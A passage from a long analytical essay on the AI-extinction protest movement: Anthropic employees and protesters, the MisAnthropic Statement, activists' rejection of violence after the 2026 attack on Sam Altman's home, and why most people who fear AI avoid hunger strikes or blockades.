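Tadepalli replies by drawing on the 2022 strike at the University of California, which he helped organise. About 48,000 academic workers stopped work, some of them for nearly six weeks, and won large pay rises. Every graduate student he talked to wanted to protest against the university, but most of them liked their own advisers and worried that striking would damage the relationship. The organisers explained, without softening their message, that the dispute was collective rather than personal, and all the professors he talked to understood. He concludes that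 employees who share the protesters' fear of RSI won't abandon them for protesting too hard.

The comparison is helpful, but the two cases differ. The graduate students could win without the professors' approval by withholding their work. Protesters outside Anthropic have no work to withhold, so they need goodwill more. The university's critics accused the professors of nothing worse than working for a stingy employer, whereas Anthropic's critics think its researchers are personally helping to build something that could kill everyone, and that criticism is very hard to present as impersonal. Tadepalli may also have heard mostly from the more understanding professors, since those who were furious about the strike might have avoided discussing it with an organiser.

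Events at Anthropic support him better. Coxon's accusation was about as harsh as any sign at the rally, and Hubinger publicly agreed with it. Staff may have accepted criticism from Coxon, a former colleague, that they would have rejected from a stranger, but at least one senior employee was willing to listen to harsh criticism.

Tadepalli also quotes an essay by Jasmine Sun, published in The New York Times the day before the rally. Sun wrote that some Anthropic employees had begun asking whether the company should stop training better models now, even without a guarantee that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists, which suggests that outside arguments were reaching them. Rudeness might make activists easier for staff to ignore, but the episode doesn't show whether gentle or harsh arguments reached them better.

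### Anthropic's reasons for carrying on

According to Sun, Amodei told the staff that Anthropic could pace itself without shooting itself in the foot. She describes his strategy as a belief that Anthropic must keep winning to keep the world safe, and that its competitors won't stop even if it does. This justifies carrying on only if rivals would build dangerous AI almost as soon without Anthropic. Being at the front must also let Anthropic make the outcome safer, through its research, its example or its influence on governments. And its presence must not speed up everyone else so much that the benefit disappears.

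If the chance of catastrophe is 20% with Anthropic in the race and 25% without it, Anthropic should stay, even though it is helping to build something with a one-in-five chance of ending in disaster. If its presence pushes OpenAI to go faster and raises the 20% to 30%, it should leave. These figures are invented and nobody knows the real ones, so well-informed people who are equally afraid of AI can disagree, with some working at Anthropic and others protesting outside it.

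Raemon examines the argument more sympathetically than most of the protesters do, and thinks that Amodei has real convictions. From conversations with some employees, Raemon understands that Anthropic doesn't intend to align a vastly superhuman AI. It plans to build the strongest system it can still align, and then use that system to improve the world's position. Raemon doesn't completely rule out that this could work. But the plan requires Anthropic to recognise the limit of what it can align before passing it, and startup founders are famously overconfident. Overconfidence is usually fine, because a company that misses an ambitious target often achieves something valuable anyway, but in this case a miss could be fatal.

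The plan also depends on Anthropic using its position to win stronger laws, and Raemon thinks the company has been steering towards "milquetoast regulations" instead. Ban RSI's campaigners point to a passage in the prospectus where Anthropic says it is "considering updates" to its safety policy to keep humans in control as AI helps to build more capable AI. Claude is already helping to build its successors while Anthropic is still considering those updates.

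Raemon told employees that they needed a very strong reason to keep doing their normal jobs instead of spending all their time and social capital on arguing with Anthropic's leaders, or on persuading politicians to pass laws that would actually stop Anthropic, OpenAI and everyone else from pursuing RSI. This was a lot to ask, because Pho reported that the listing had created new paper millionaires in San Francisco, and a law that stopped RSI could make their shares worth far less.

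### The MisAnthropic Statement

About 90 prominent people signed a much less friendly message at the time of the share offering. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build the same self-improving AI that it warns about, using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Its contact addresses belong to the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, signed the statement.

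Anthropic's prospectus largely supports the accusation that it is building what it warns about. The accusations about pledges and lobbying need more evidence than a three-sentence statement can hold, and Anthropic could fairly object to the word "quietly" if it announced the changes itself. The claim that Anthropic is not safe depends partly on what people compare it with, since a company can easily be the most careful in its industry and still be much too dangerous.

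The signatories include Fournes and Meindertsma of PauseAI, Holly Elmore, who founded its American branch, and Samin. People who reject hunger strikes and blockades can still be harsh critics of the companies. Samin, for example, wanted the strikers to eat but also wanted the public to reject what the statement calls Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power".

Other signatories don't share the movement's fears at all. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity, and Guillaume Verdon, under the name Beff Jezos, helped start a movement for building AI faster. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. They could all sign without believing that superintelligence is dangerous, because the statement mainly accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy and a hunger for power. The range of names makes it harder for Anthropic to dismiss its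 critics as a few doomsayers. But the signatories could not have agreed on what Anthropic should do next, and the statement doesn't ask it to stop anything in particular.

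## Violence and why the organised groups reject it

PauseAI and Stop AI disagree about breaking the law, but both forbid violence. In November 2025 Stop AI had to apply that rule to one of its founders, Sam Kirchner, who was about to stand trial for the blockades of OpenAI.

### Kirchner's break with Stop AI

Morgan gives the fullest account of the quarrel. Kirchner apparently disliked the group's move away from its bluntest warnings about extinction and stormed out of a planning meeting. He came back later and asked for access to the group's money. When Matthew Hall, the new leader, refused, Kirchner allegedly hit him several times in the head. According to Hall, Kirchner also said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but Stop AI expelled him.

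Just before 4 a.m. on 21 November, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI, according to *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*, a forum post with extracts from that article. A member of the group warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies. Later that day OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. The technology blog Techdirt, citing Wired, says staff received an internal alert that an activist had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and might have tried to acquire weapons. Fortune reports that callers told police he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people".

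Stop AI's own statement was more cautious. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, quotes the group as saying that Kirchner's erratic behaviour and "statements he made renouncing nonviolence" had made the man he assaulted fear that Kirchner might get a weapon. Members told reporters that they knew of no specific threat. One man's fear of what Kirchner might do may have turned, through retelling, into a report of what he had tried to do, or the callers may have known something the other members did not. A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner that day for missing a court hearing, not for the alleged assault or any threat.

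Kirchner's bicycle and camping gear were gone from his house. He was still missing in April 2026, according to Fortune. In July, *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* (קאהאן, 2026), a report for the Israeli news site ynet, described the disappearance of a leading activist, presumably Kirchner, as mysterious. Kirchner's friends told reporters that he had been under great stress and could not stop thinking that AI might harm his sister. Wynd Kaufmyn thought he was depressed and wanted to help him, but found him guarded.

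Stop AI breaks the law as a matter of policy, so it had obvious reasons not to call the police about a co-founder. Its decision to call them anyway is better evidence that its members were sincere about nonviolence than anything on its website.

### Attacks and threats in 2026

The most serious attack came on 10 April 2026. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Villalobos (2026) swore that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco at about 3:37 a.m., setting fire to the top of a gate. Nobody was hurt. Within an hour and a half, Moreno-Gama was at OpenAI's headquarters, where police arrested him. Security staff there said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

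Officers found a document on Moreno-Gama that, according to the affidavit, called for the killing of AI executives and listed names and addresses. In the first part he wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he had to lead by example and "show that I am fully sincere in my message". The second part was about "our impending extinction". This is a horrible version of the costly-signal reasoning behind a hunger strike, because he allegedly meant to prove his sincerity by taking someone else's life rather than by suffering himself.

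Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes incendiary devices. Courthouse News reports eight state charges as well, including two of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty in state court in May, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. Officials had not said by then whether Altman was home during the attack.

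His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The judge considered the defendant a danger to the public and kept him in custody. In July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though the defence was not yet asking for that. Ward said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors have to show they have enough evidence for a trial.

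*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police also wanted to identify a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call suggests that she knew he was in San Francisco, but not that she knew why he was there.

Moreno-Gama had slight contact with both protest groups, which say he was never a member. PauseAI told Fortune that he had joined its public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act." He also joined Stop AI's online forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says it firmly told him it would, and that he then stopped posting, several months before the attack.

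Two days after the firebombing, gunfire hit Altman's home. Police arrested two people who had allegedly fired from a car, but it was unclear whether they had deliberately targeted the house (Shapiro, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire*, 2026). The police announcement named neither Altman nor a motive (Washington Examiner, *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack*, 2026), so the shooting is not good evidence of anything about AI.

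Anthropic has also received threats. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes a man who entered the company's lobby on 15 April and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt and police made no arrest. The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened its employees' children as "punishment" for something he accused the company of stealing. San Francisco police responded to several other threats against Anthropic and OpenAI staff.

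On 3 December, AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) described a much less alarming case. The man had told Claude in November that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters, apparently as a joke after the chatbot's answers frustrated him. Counting him as part of a violent movement against AI would be silly. The job applicant's grievance was about theft, and Moreno-Gama is the only person in these cases known to have written about extinction.

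### The groups' reasons

Some of Stop AI's members plainly think violence would be wrong even if it worked. In December 2025, a few weeks after Kirchner vanished, the group held what it called a vigil for humanity outside San Francisco City Hall. Morgan describes members with lanterns praying for the protection of every human life, including those of AI company employees, which they called "sacred and important too". It would be hard to campaign against a threat to everyone's life while treating some lives as expendable. PauseAI's American branch said after the lockdown that its task was to deliver a moral message and never a threat.

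Violence would also fail to stop AI development. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would be fatal whoever built it, so they want governments to stop every developer in every country. An attack on one company would leave its competitors at work, and would probably not stop even that company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened within days to follow him to Microsoft, and he was reinstated in less than a week. Employees who were ready to continue the work elsewhere after his dismissal would be unlikely to give it up if he were killed.

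Critics often quote Yudkowsky against himself. In a 2023 article for Time, he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban. He was writing about governments, and he opposes violence by individuals. Most people accept a similar distinction, that police may use force in situations where private citizens may not. But a frightened reader who sees no government enforcing a ban may wonder why he should wait for one. Yudkowsky's best answer is that only governments could make a ban cover everybody, and that violence would achieve nothing without such a ban.

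The groups also fear that violence would discredit them, and the attack on Altman's house supports that fear. PauseAI's American branch and Stop AI had no part in it, but both had to spend the week explaining themselves. Holly Elmore, who runs the PauseAI branch, was flying to Washington that week for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed, reporters asked her about the attacker. She told Fortune that her group was "being really smeared" with a connection to him. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI said that some of its members had become anxious about being associated with the attack.

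Violence also risks repression. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the federal prosecutor for the region promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy. That label would reasonably describe what he allegedly did. But measures against a violent few could spread to others who share their opinions. Animal rights campaigners have seen this happen. After activists harassed and threatened people connected with an animal testing company, Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in 2006, and civil liberties lawyers complained that it was broad enough to frighten lawful protesters.

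Companies may also watch their critics more closely. Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activism against AI. A company whose staff receive death threats has every right to watch for them. But a system that tracked activism in general would also cover people planning an ordinary rally, and employees who wanted to talk to protesters might decide it was safer not to. Lawful campaigners rely heavily on sympathetic insiders, so violence would damage their strategy more than almost anything the companies could do unprovoked.

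These practical reasons are persuasive but not enough alone. Someone who opposed violence only because it doesn't work would have no objection left if he convinced himself that a particular attack would succeed. People who are desperate and alone are bad at judging this, and Moreno-Gama seems to have thought others would join him. A flat rule against violence protects against that kind of mistake because members don't have to work out the consequences for themselves.

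### Do warnings of extinction incite violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, thinks the groups are avoiding their share of the blame. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but argues that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can be "radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric, even without explicit calls for violence". She told Fortune that when prominent writers such as Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action. Techdirt also calls for a closer look at how abstract fears of technology turn into threats against the people building it.

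The critics have some evidence. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote about extinction in the same document in which he called for killings, so the idea probably had something to do with his choice of target. He and Kirchner both moved from PauseAI towards the more confrontational Stop AI, and then out of organised protest. Some of the movement's language could also encourage listeners to think in terms of self-defence. David Krueger, while urging nonviolent action, compared the companies' conduct to holding a gun to everyone's head, and most people would think it permissible to hit someone who was doing that.

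Another reading of the two men's paths is that the groups acted as they should. Elmore says she threw Kirchner and Reichstadter out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. Stop AI expelled Kirchner after the alleged assault and told Moreno-Gama that talk of violence would get him banned. Two cases are too few to show whether the groups made these men more extreme or attracted men who were already heading that way. Moreno-Gama's alleged psychosis makes his case harder still to interpret. His parents said his mental health problems were recent and he had never harmed anyone. He might have turned to violence because he was ill and chosen his target because of the warnings about AI.

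Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping campaigners for regulation or a pause together with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the campaign groups, and dangerous to ignore their concerns. In his account, the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about losing their livelihoods.

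The warnings also come from the heads of AI companies. Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. After the attack, Local News Matters quoted Altman as asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", but he also said that much criticism of AI came from sincere concern about very high stakes. If telling the public that AI might kill everyone is incitement, the heads of the leading companies are guilty of it too, and they have much larger audiences than Elmore.

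Large audiences make violence nearly impossible to eliminate. If a warning reached 100 million people, as Coxon's did, and led one in 10 million of them to attack somebody, there would be ten attacks. The real rate is unknown. Elmore's group vets its volunteers, but vetting can't stop someone who reads a post at home and never volunteers. The firebombing came five months before Coxon's posts, when far fewer people were hearing about extinction, so violence has not simply risen and fallen with the size of the audience.

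Even if this risk is real, people need not keep quiet about a danger they believe in, just as doctors announce epidemics although some people panic. But campaigners can choose how they give the warning, and some of Stop AI's own people partly agree with Weiss-Blatt about this. After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt, by then an adviser to the group, asked activists on X to act with care and to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. Remmelt is not optimistic about the long run, but he objected to the date, which can make a frightened person feel he has a year or two left and nothing to lose. Kaufmyn told Morgan that the group wanted to be honest about the stakes without making the message "all doom".

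Nonviolent protest may well keep many frightened people away from violence, as Sizemore hopes. But it was not enough for Kirchner, who had helped start a protest group, or for Moreno-Gama, who had found two such groups online.

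## Does believing in the danger commit a person to drastic action?

Kirchner and Moreno-Gama were exceptions. Most people who expect AI to threaten everyone's life behave much more calmly than that belief seems to call for. Pho opened the Mission Local article with Callender talking about his risk of dying, and asked in the headline whether the movement was "ready for drastic measures". The word "ready" suggests that the movement's beliefs naturally lead to hunger strikes and blockades, and that most members are not yet prepared to take part in them.

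People in the movement have asked much the same question. The forum post *Why aren’t we engaging in direct action* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth will die, then lists tactics taken mostly from British climate activists, including slow marches, roadblocks, occupations and "performative vandalism".

The historian Rutger Bregman ended his video "Yes, you should panic about AI" by telling viewers to call their representatives, protest, donate and talk to people. Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, finds this ending ludicrous. If Bregman is right about the danger, Foster asks, shouldn't people be burning down the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic? Foster doubts that the apocalypse is coming, so his question is mainly meant to show that the believers' behaviour doesn't fit their belief.

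### The argument from belief to action

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Extinction from AI is likely and near.
2. Anyone who believes this should do whatever most reduces the risk.
3. Hunger strikes and blockades reduce it more than the alternatives do.
4. So believers should use these tactics, and those who don't are insincere or inconsistent.

The accusation at the end doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true. Someone who believes the first two but doubts the third won't take drastic action. If the third is true, he has made a mistake about tactics, but he hasn't lied or contradicted himself. To show that he had, a critic would have to show that he accepts all three premises. Even then, he might just be scared or weak-willed, like a smoker who knows that cigarettes could kill him.

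Foster's version also implies more than most people would accept. If people must match their response to the size of the danger, they can't stop at Callender's hunger strike, because arson is more drastic. Anyone who admires Callender but opposes arson already thinks that what people should do depends on more than the size of the danger.

### How likely and how near?

Believers disagree a lot about the first premise. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ran from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%, and most of the group thought humanity would probably avoid both outcomes. The median respondent gave even odds that AI would be able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2033.

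Extinction is also only part of what people mean by doom. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, has put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes a more alarming post from November, in which Shlegeris gave maybe a 20% chance that within a year AI would stop people from living normally, because they were dead, enslaved, caught up in a war or something similar.

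Foster's argument would lose little of its force if "likely" became "quite possible", because a 10% chance of losing 8 billion people is equivalent to 800 million deaths on average. The expected date of the crisis probably matters more. Someone who expects it next year has no time to build a mass movement or train as a lawyer, while someone who expects it in 2033 might. A person who puts the risk at 10% over the next decade also thinks there is a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and having to live with any criminal record or heart damage from protesting.

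### Must people do whatever helps most?

Hardly anyone lives by the second premise. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people should give to famine relief until giving more would hurt them about as much as it helped others. Many readers agree that relief saves lives and still keep most of their income, and nobody takes this as evidence that they don't believe in famines.

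Some philosophers think readers who accept the danger but don't take drastic action are doing nothing wrong. Samuel Scheffler argued in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that people may give their own lives and projects more weight than an impartial observer would. On this view a hunger strike can be admirable without being a duty. Many people also think that some acts are wrong even when they would do good overall. That would rule out arson and perhaps blockades, but not hunger strikes, since strikers mainly harm themselves.

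The premise is harder for effective altruists to dismiss, because they talk so much about doing the most good. But even someone who fully accepts it may have more useful things to do than sit outside Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a couple of years after founding Palisade Research, Jeffrey Ladish decided that there was now plenty of research and that the field needed people to explain it to the public. He has since appeared in a viral video with Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc*, which had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026. Coxon could resign from Anthropic, an option the protesters outside didn't have. Callender says he will stop if he decides his time would be better spent on something else, so even he doesn't think his belief would require a hunger strike if he had something more useful to do.

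### High stakes don't show that an act helps

Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, by the sums given earlier for would-be martyrs. Suppose a blockade has a 50% chance of doing that, by getting people to pay attention, and a 50% chance of raising the risk by 1.2 in a million, by making the cause look mad. The blockade would save 4,000 lives and lose 4,800 on average, a net loss of 800.

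Higher stakes multiply the expected loss but can't turn it into a gain. If 100 billion lives depended on the outcome, counting future generations, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives.

With these figures, a protester would have to be about 55% sure that the blockade would help before it broke even. The third premise says that drastic tactics beat the alternatives, so breaking even is not enough. Suppose the protester could instead spend the time on lawful campaigning that would save 800 lives on average. At 60% confidence, the blockade is worth 960 lives and is the better choice. At 55% it is worth only 80, and the campaigning is ten times as good. These figures are invented, but nobody can really tell 55% from 60% when guessing how the public will react to a blockade, so two people who are equally frightened and equally honest could easily disagree about which option is better.

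Some people in the field think that even lawful mass protest could do harm. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht worries that a popular movement would bring chaos into AI policy, as fights over jobs are also likely to do. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he also fears that association with "perceived crackpot protesters" would hurt sensible organisations. He may be too pessimistic, but anyone who agrees with him has a reason to avoid hunger strikes and blockades even if they believe in the danger.

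Foster gives a reason for preferring stronger action than phone calls. He sees little sign that the US government will stop AI companies, and says that politicians of all kinds seem more likely to help them build data centres. If he is right, phoning a senator may well be useless, but that doesn't mean anything else would work. His own example is the Italian and German anarchists who went to Spain in the 1930s to fight Franco. They acted as if they believed in the danger, but Franco still won the war.

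Foster also seems to assume that a sensible response to a terrible danger must look extreme. People who learn they have cancer mostly go to appointments and take their medicine on time. That can look oddly passive, but they think it gives them the best chance of living.

### Why do most believers hold back?

The gap that Pho describes has at least six possible explanations, none of which requires insincerity. Each leads to a different prediction.

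| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it were true |
|---|---|
| People are less sure of the danger than they sound | Those who give higher probabilities or earlier dates in private take part more |
| They doubt that the tactics work | Opponents of the tactics are as worried as the protesters, and good evidence of success would change their minds |
| They are waiting for others to go first | Many would commit themselves on condition that enough others did |
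| They have jobs and friends in the industry | People with the same beliefs but no such ties take part more |
| They are afraid of arrest | They turn up to lawful protests and avoid blockades |
| They have moral limits | They would refuse even if the tactic were certain to work and nobody would be punished |

Fear of arrest and moral objections can't explain low turnout at lawful protests, because nobody expects to be arrested for holding a sign on the pavement and few people think it is immoral. Yet in 2024 Holly Elmore of PauseAI's American branch said that her group's protests were often very small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Fear of arrest and moral objections may still explain why somebody who comes to a rally won't block a doorway. But hunger strikes, like rallies, are normally legal, and only about half a dozen people are known to have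 gone on one over AI since September 2025. The danger to health no doubt put others off.

Elmore was describing a culture as well as a judgment about what works. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, called most AI advocacy "insider-focused: expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy" in a report quoted by Transformer. People who have spent years learning to write careful policy papers may dislike chanting for reasons that have little to do with whether it works.

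Lack of belief is a poor explanation for why safety researchers avoid drastic action. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts rated the claim that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. Weak belief is a much better explanation for why the rest of the profession avoids such action. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but a person can be concerned about something without thinking it likely.

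Doubt about the tactics fits the evidence better. The people surveyed before the February 2026 summit could choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy work, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States, while only 15% chose technical safety research. So this group wanted more pressure on governments and companies, apparently through institutions. Organisers had invited people who already worked on these risks, so the answers don't represent AI researchers in general.

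In a smaller poll, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, about 30 users of the forum LessWrong generally preferred a global pause, either now or soon, and there was almost no support for a unilateral one. Someone with those views might share all of Reichstadter's fear and still disagree with his demand that Anthropic stop regardless of what its rivals did. The voters also tended to think it was fine to work on safety even at one of the less careful companies.

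Neither survey covered hunger strikes or blockades, and forum comments are a bad substitute. One effective altruist, who had reviewed the evidence on large peaceful protests, complained in the discussion of Reichstadter's hunger strike that members were too quick to call such strikes useless. Seven readers marked their agreement and none disagreed, which surprised him. He wondered whether critics of a tactic are more likely to comment on it, which would make the movement look more hostile to hunger strikes than it is.

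#### Waiting for others

A group can stay quiet even when nearly everyone in it is willing to act. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how in 1978 with an example of 100 people in a square. One will start a riot alone, a second will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who will join once 99 are. All 100 end up rioting. But if the second person needs to see two rioters instead of one, the first riots alone and nobody joins. The two crowds are almost identical, yet an observer who judged people's feelings by their behaviour would badly misjudge the second crowd.

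In September 2025, Reichstadter went on hunger strike, Trazzi followed him, and Sheremet followed Trazzi. This looked a little like the start of such a chain, but it stopped very early.

Waiting for others to join is probably more important for employees, since a company can replace one researcher who walks out much more easily than 500. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, suggests a conditional pledge. Each researcher would promise to step away for a set number of months from work on making AI more capable, if enough people at every leading company promised the same. Until then, a website would keep the names secret and publish only the number of signatures at each company, without naming the companies.

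The proposal would begin with a survey asking employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what was stopping them. This could separate people who are waiting for others to sign from people who would refuse no matter how many others did. It would be hard to run, because researchers would have to prove where they worked without their employers finding out. The proposal's author had no real solution to that and was not in a position to lead the project.

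#### Jobs and friends

The same proposal lists the risks of a walkout for researchers. Some could lose their jobs, and some couldn't manage without pay for several months. Employees on H-1B visas would have only 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were dismissed. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, so this deadline would affect many people, though some now have permanent residence or citizenship.

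At the November rally, Hu felt conflicted about having friends who work for AI companies. Another campaigner resolved the same conflict by announcing on the Effective Altruism Forum that they would no longer be friends with anyone who worked for an AI company, though such people could still get in touch to share damaging information or ask for help leaving. Most people would find it very hard to give up friends for the sake of a clear conscience.

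Jobs and friends may also change what people believe. Someone who works at Anthropic hears the arguments for staying every day from colleagues he respects, and may come to find them convincing. Asking him whether his job is holding him back from drastic action would not reveal this influence, because he would sincerely say no. Researchers would learn more by asking the same people about their beliefs before they join, while they work there and after they leave.

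Researchers could test what holds back safety workers outside the companies by describing a blockade to several hundred of them and asking each whether they would join. The description would vary at random, telling some that 1,000 others had signed up, some that the police had promised not to arrest anyone, and some that earlier blockades had shifted public opinion. The detail that produced the most volunteers would show which obstacle mattered most, at least for what people say they would do. Until somebody runs such a study, the best-supported explanations are doubt about the tactics and a preference for working through institutions. Inside the companies, fear of losing their jobs and waiting for others to act first are probably important too.

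### Is holding back a sign of insincerity?

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for Pull The Plug, directly charges that the warnings are insincere, calling them "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism" and listing a series of failed predictions by technology executives. But Jones's main example is Coxon, who gave up his job. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, saying that most "tech geeks" don't resign over the possibility that what they are building could end humanity. Coxon's resignation is evidence that he meant what he said, and he didn't have to go hungry or break the law to show it.

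Wennerberg is willing to believe that safety researchers mean what they say, and asks why they struggle so much to convince everyone else. He thinks Hubinger mentioned the possible death of all humans as if it were a fun fact, and that Shlegeris buried it in dry qualifications. He writes that he would be out of his mind with fear if he thought there was a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year. He says nobody would accuse Stop AI's members of not believing in the danger.

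He is right about how this looks, but a calm voice is weak evidence of calm beliefs. When Chesley Sullenberger's airliner lost both engines over New York in 2009, he told air traffic control, "We're gonna be in the Hudson." Pilots train themselves to talk like that because panic would make a crash more likely. Wennerberg acknowledges that safety researchers see their own composure in much the same way. He also suspects that they secretly enjoy the thought of apocalypse. He notes that the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario describes a future with superintelligence in lurid detail but gives only a few short paragraphs to one in which nobody builds it. The second future may need less description because life in it would be much as it is now.

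A campaigner's refusal to fast reveals little about whether their fear is real. In the earlier hunger strike example, which used invented figures, a ten-day fast moved an onlooker from even odds to 100 to 1 that the fear was real. If the campaigner doesn't fast, the onlooker should go from 50% only to about 49.98%, because almost nobody, sincere or not, would fast for ten days.

Refusing to do something easy, without a good reason, is much stronger evidence of insincerity. If 80% of sincere believers would sign a petition for a treaty when asked, and only 20% of people exaggerating their belief would, the exaggerators are four times as likely to refuse. Critics who want to identify insincere believers would therefore learn more from whether people sign, donate, vote or change careers.

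Climate change is a good comparison, because many people accept the same science but act on it very differently. Fabian Dablander and colleagues surveyed 9,220 scientists in 115 countries for a 2024 paper in *Nature Climate Change*. Most were worried about climate change, but only about 23% had joined a legal protest and about 10% had taken part in civil disobedience. The true figures are probably lower, because scientists who take action are more likely to answer such a survey. Not taking part in civil disobedience clearly doesn't show that a scientist disbelieves in global warming.

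Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that having a variety of tactics is one of the climate movement's strengths. Some campaigners protest in the street, while others buy shares in energy companies to put pressure on them from within or try to elect green candidates, but they agree on the overall goal. People also change tactics without changing their beliefs. Extinction Rebellion gave up public disruption as its main tactic in 2023, though its members still feared climate breakdown.

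Few climate scientists expect everyone to die within ten years, so one might expect people who fear AI to do more than they do. Some have done a great deal, by changing careers or leaving well-paid jobs. People who say that AI may well kill everyone but work to make it more capable have much more to explain than someone who won't go on hunger strike. They may have an honest answer, such as Amodei's belief that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead.

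## Do hunger strikes and blockades work?

People who avoid hunger strikes because they doubt the tactic works could be wrong. Researchers have studied protests for decades, mostly those about climate change, civil rights and the treatment of animals, and their answer depends on what "work" means. A protest can get a company or government to do what the protesters ask, shift opinion among people who only read about it, or recruit activists and donors. A hunger strike could, for example, bring in 50 volunteers without changing Anthropic's plans.

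### Winning the demand

*Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008) looked at hunger strikes between 1906 and 2004, using reports from the New York Times, The Economist and the news digest Keesing's. Most of the strikes were small and short, and they were "relatively successful" against governments. The true success rate is probably lower than press reports suggest, because an editor is more likely to notice a strike that lasts for weeks or makes a minister back down than one abandoned after four days.

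A striker who asks for little can also succeed without changing much. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny went on hunger strike in prison in 2021 because officials would not let his own doctors treat him. They gave way after 24 days and he ended the strike, according to USC Dornsife's *Inmates’ hunger strikes take powerful stands against injustice*, but he stayed in prison and died there in 2024. If Amodei had agreed to meet Reichstadter, a researcher might have recorded at least a partial success, even though Anthropic would probably have gone on training models.

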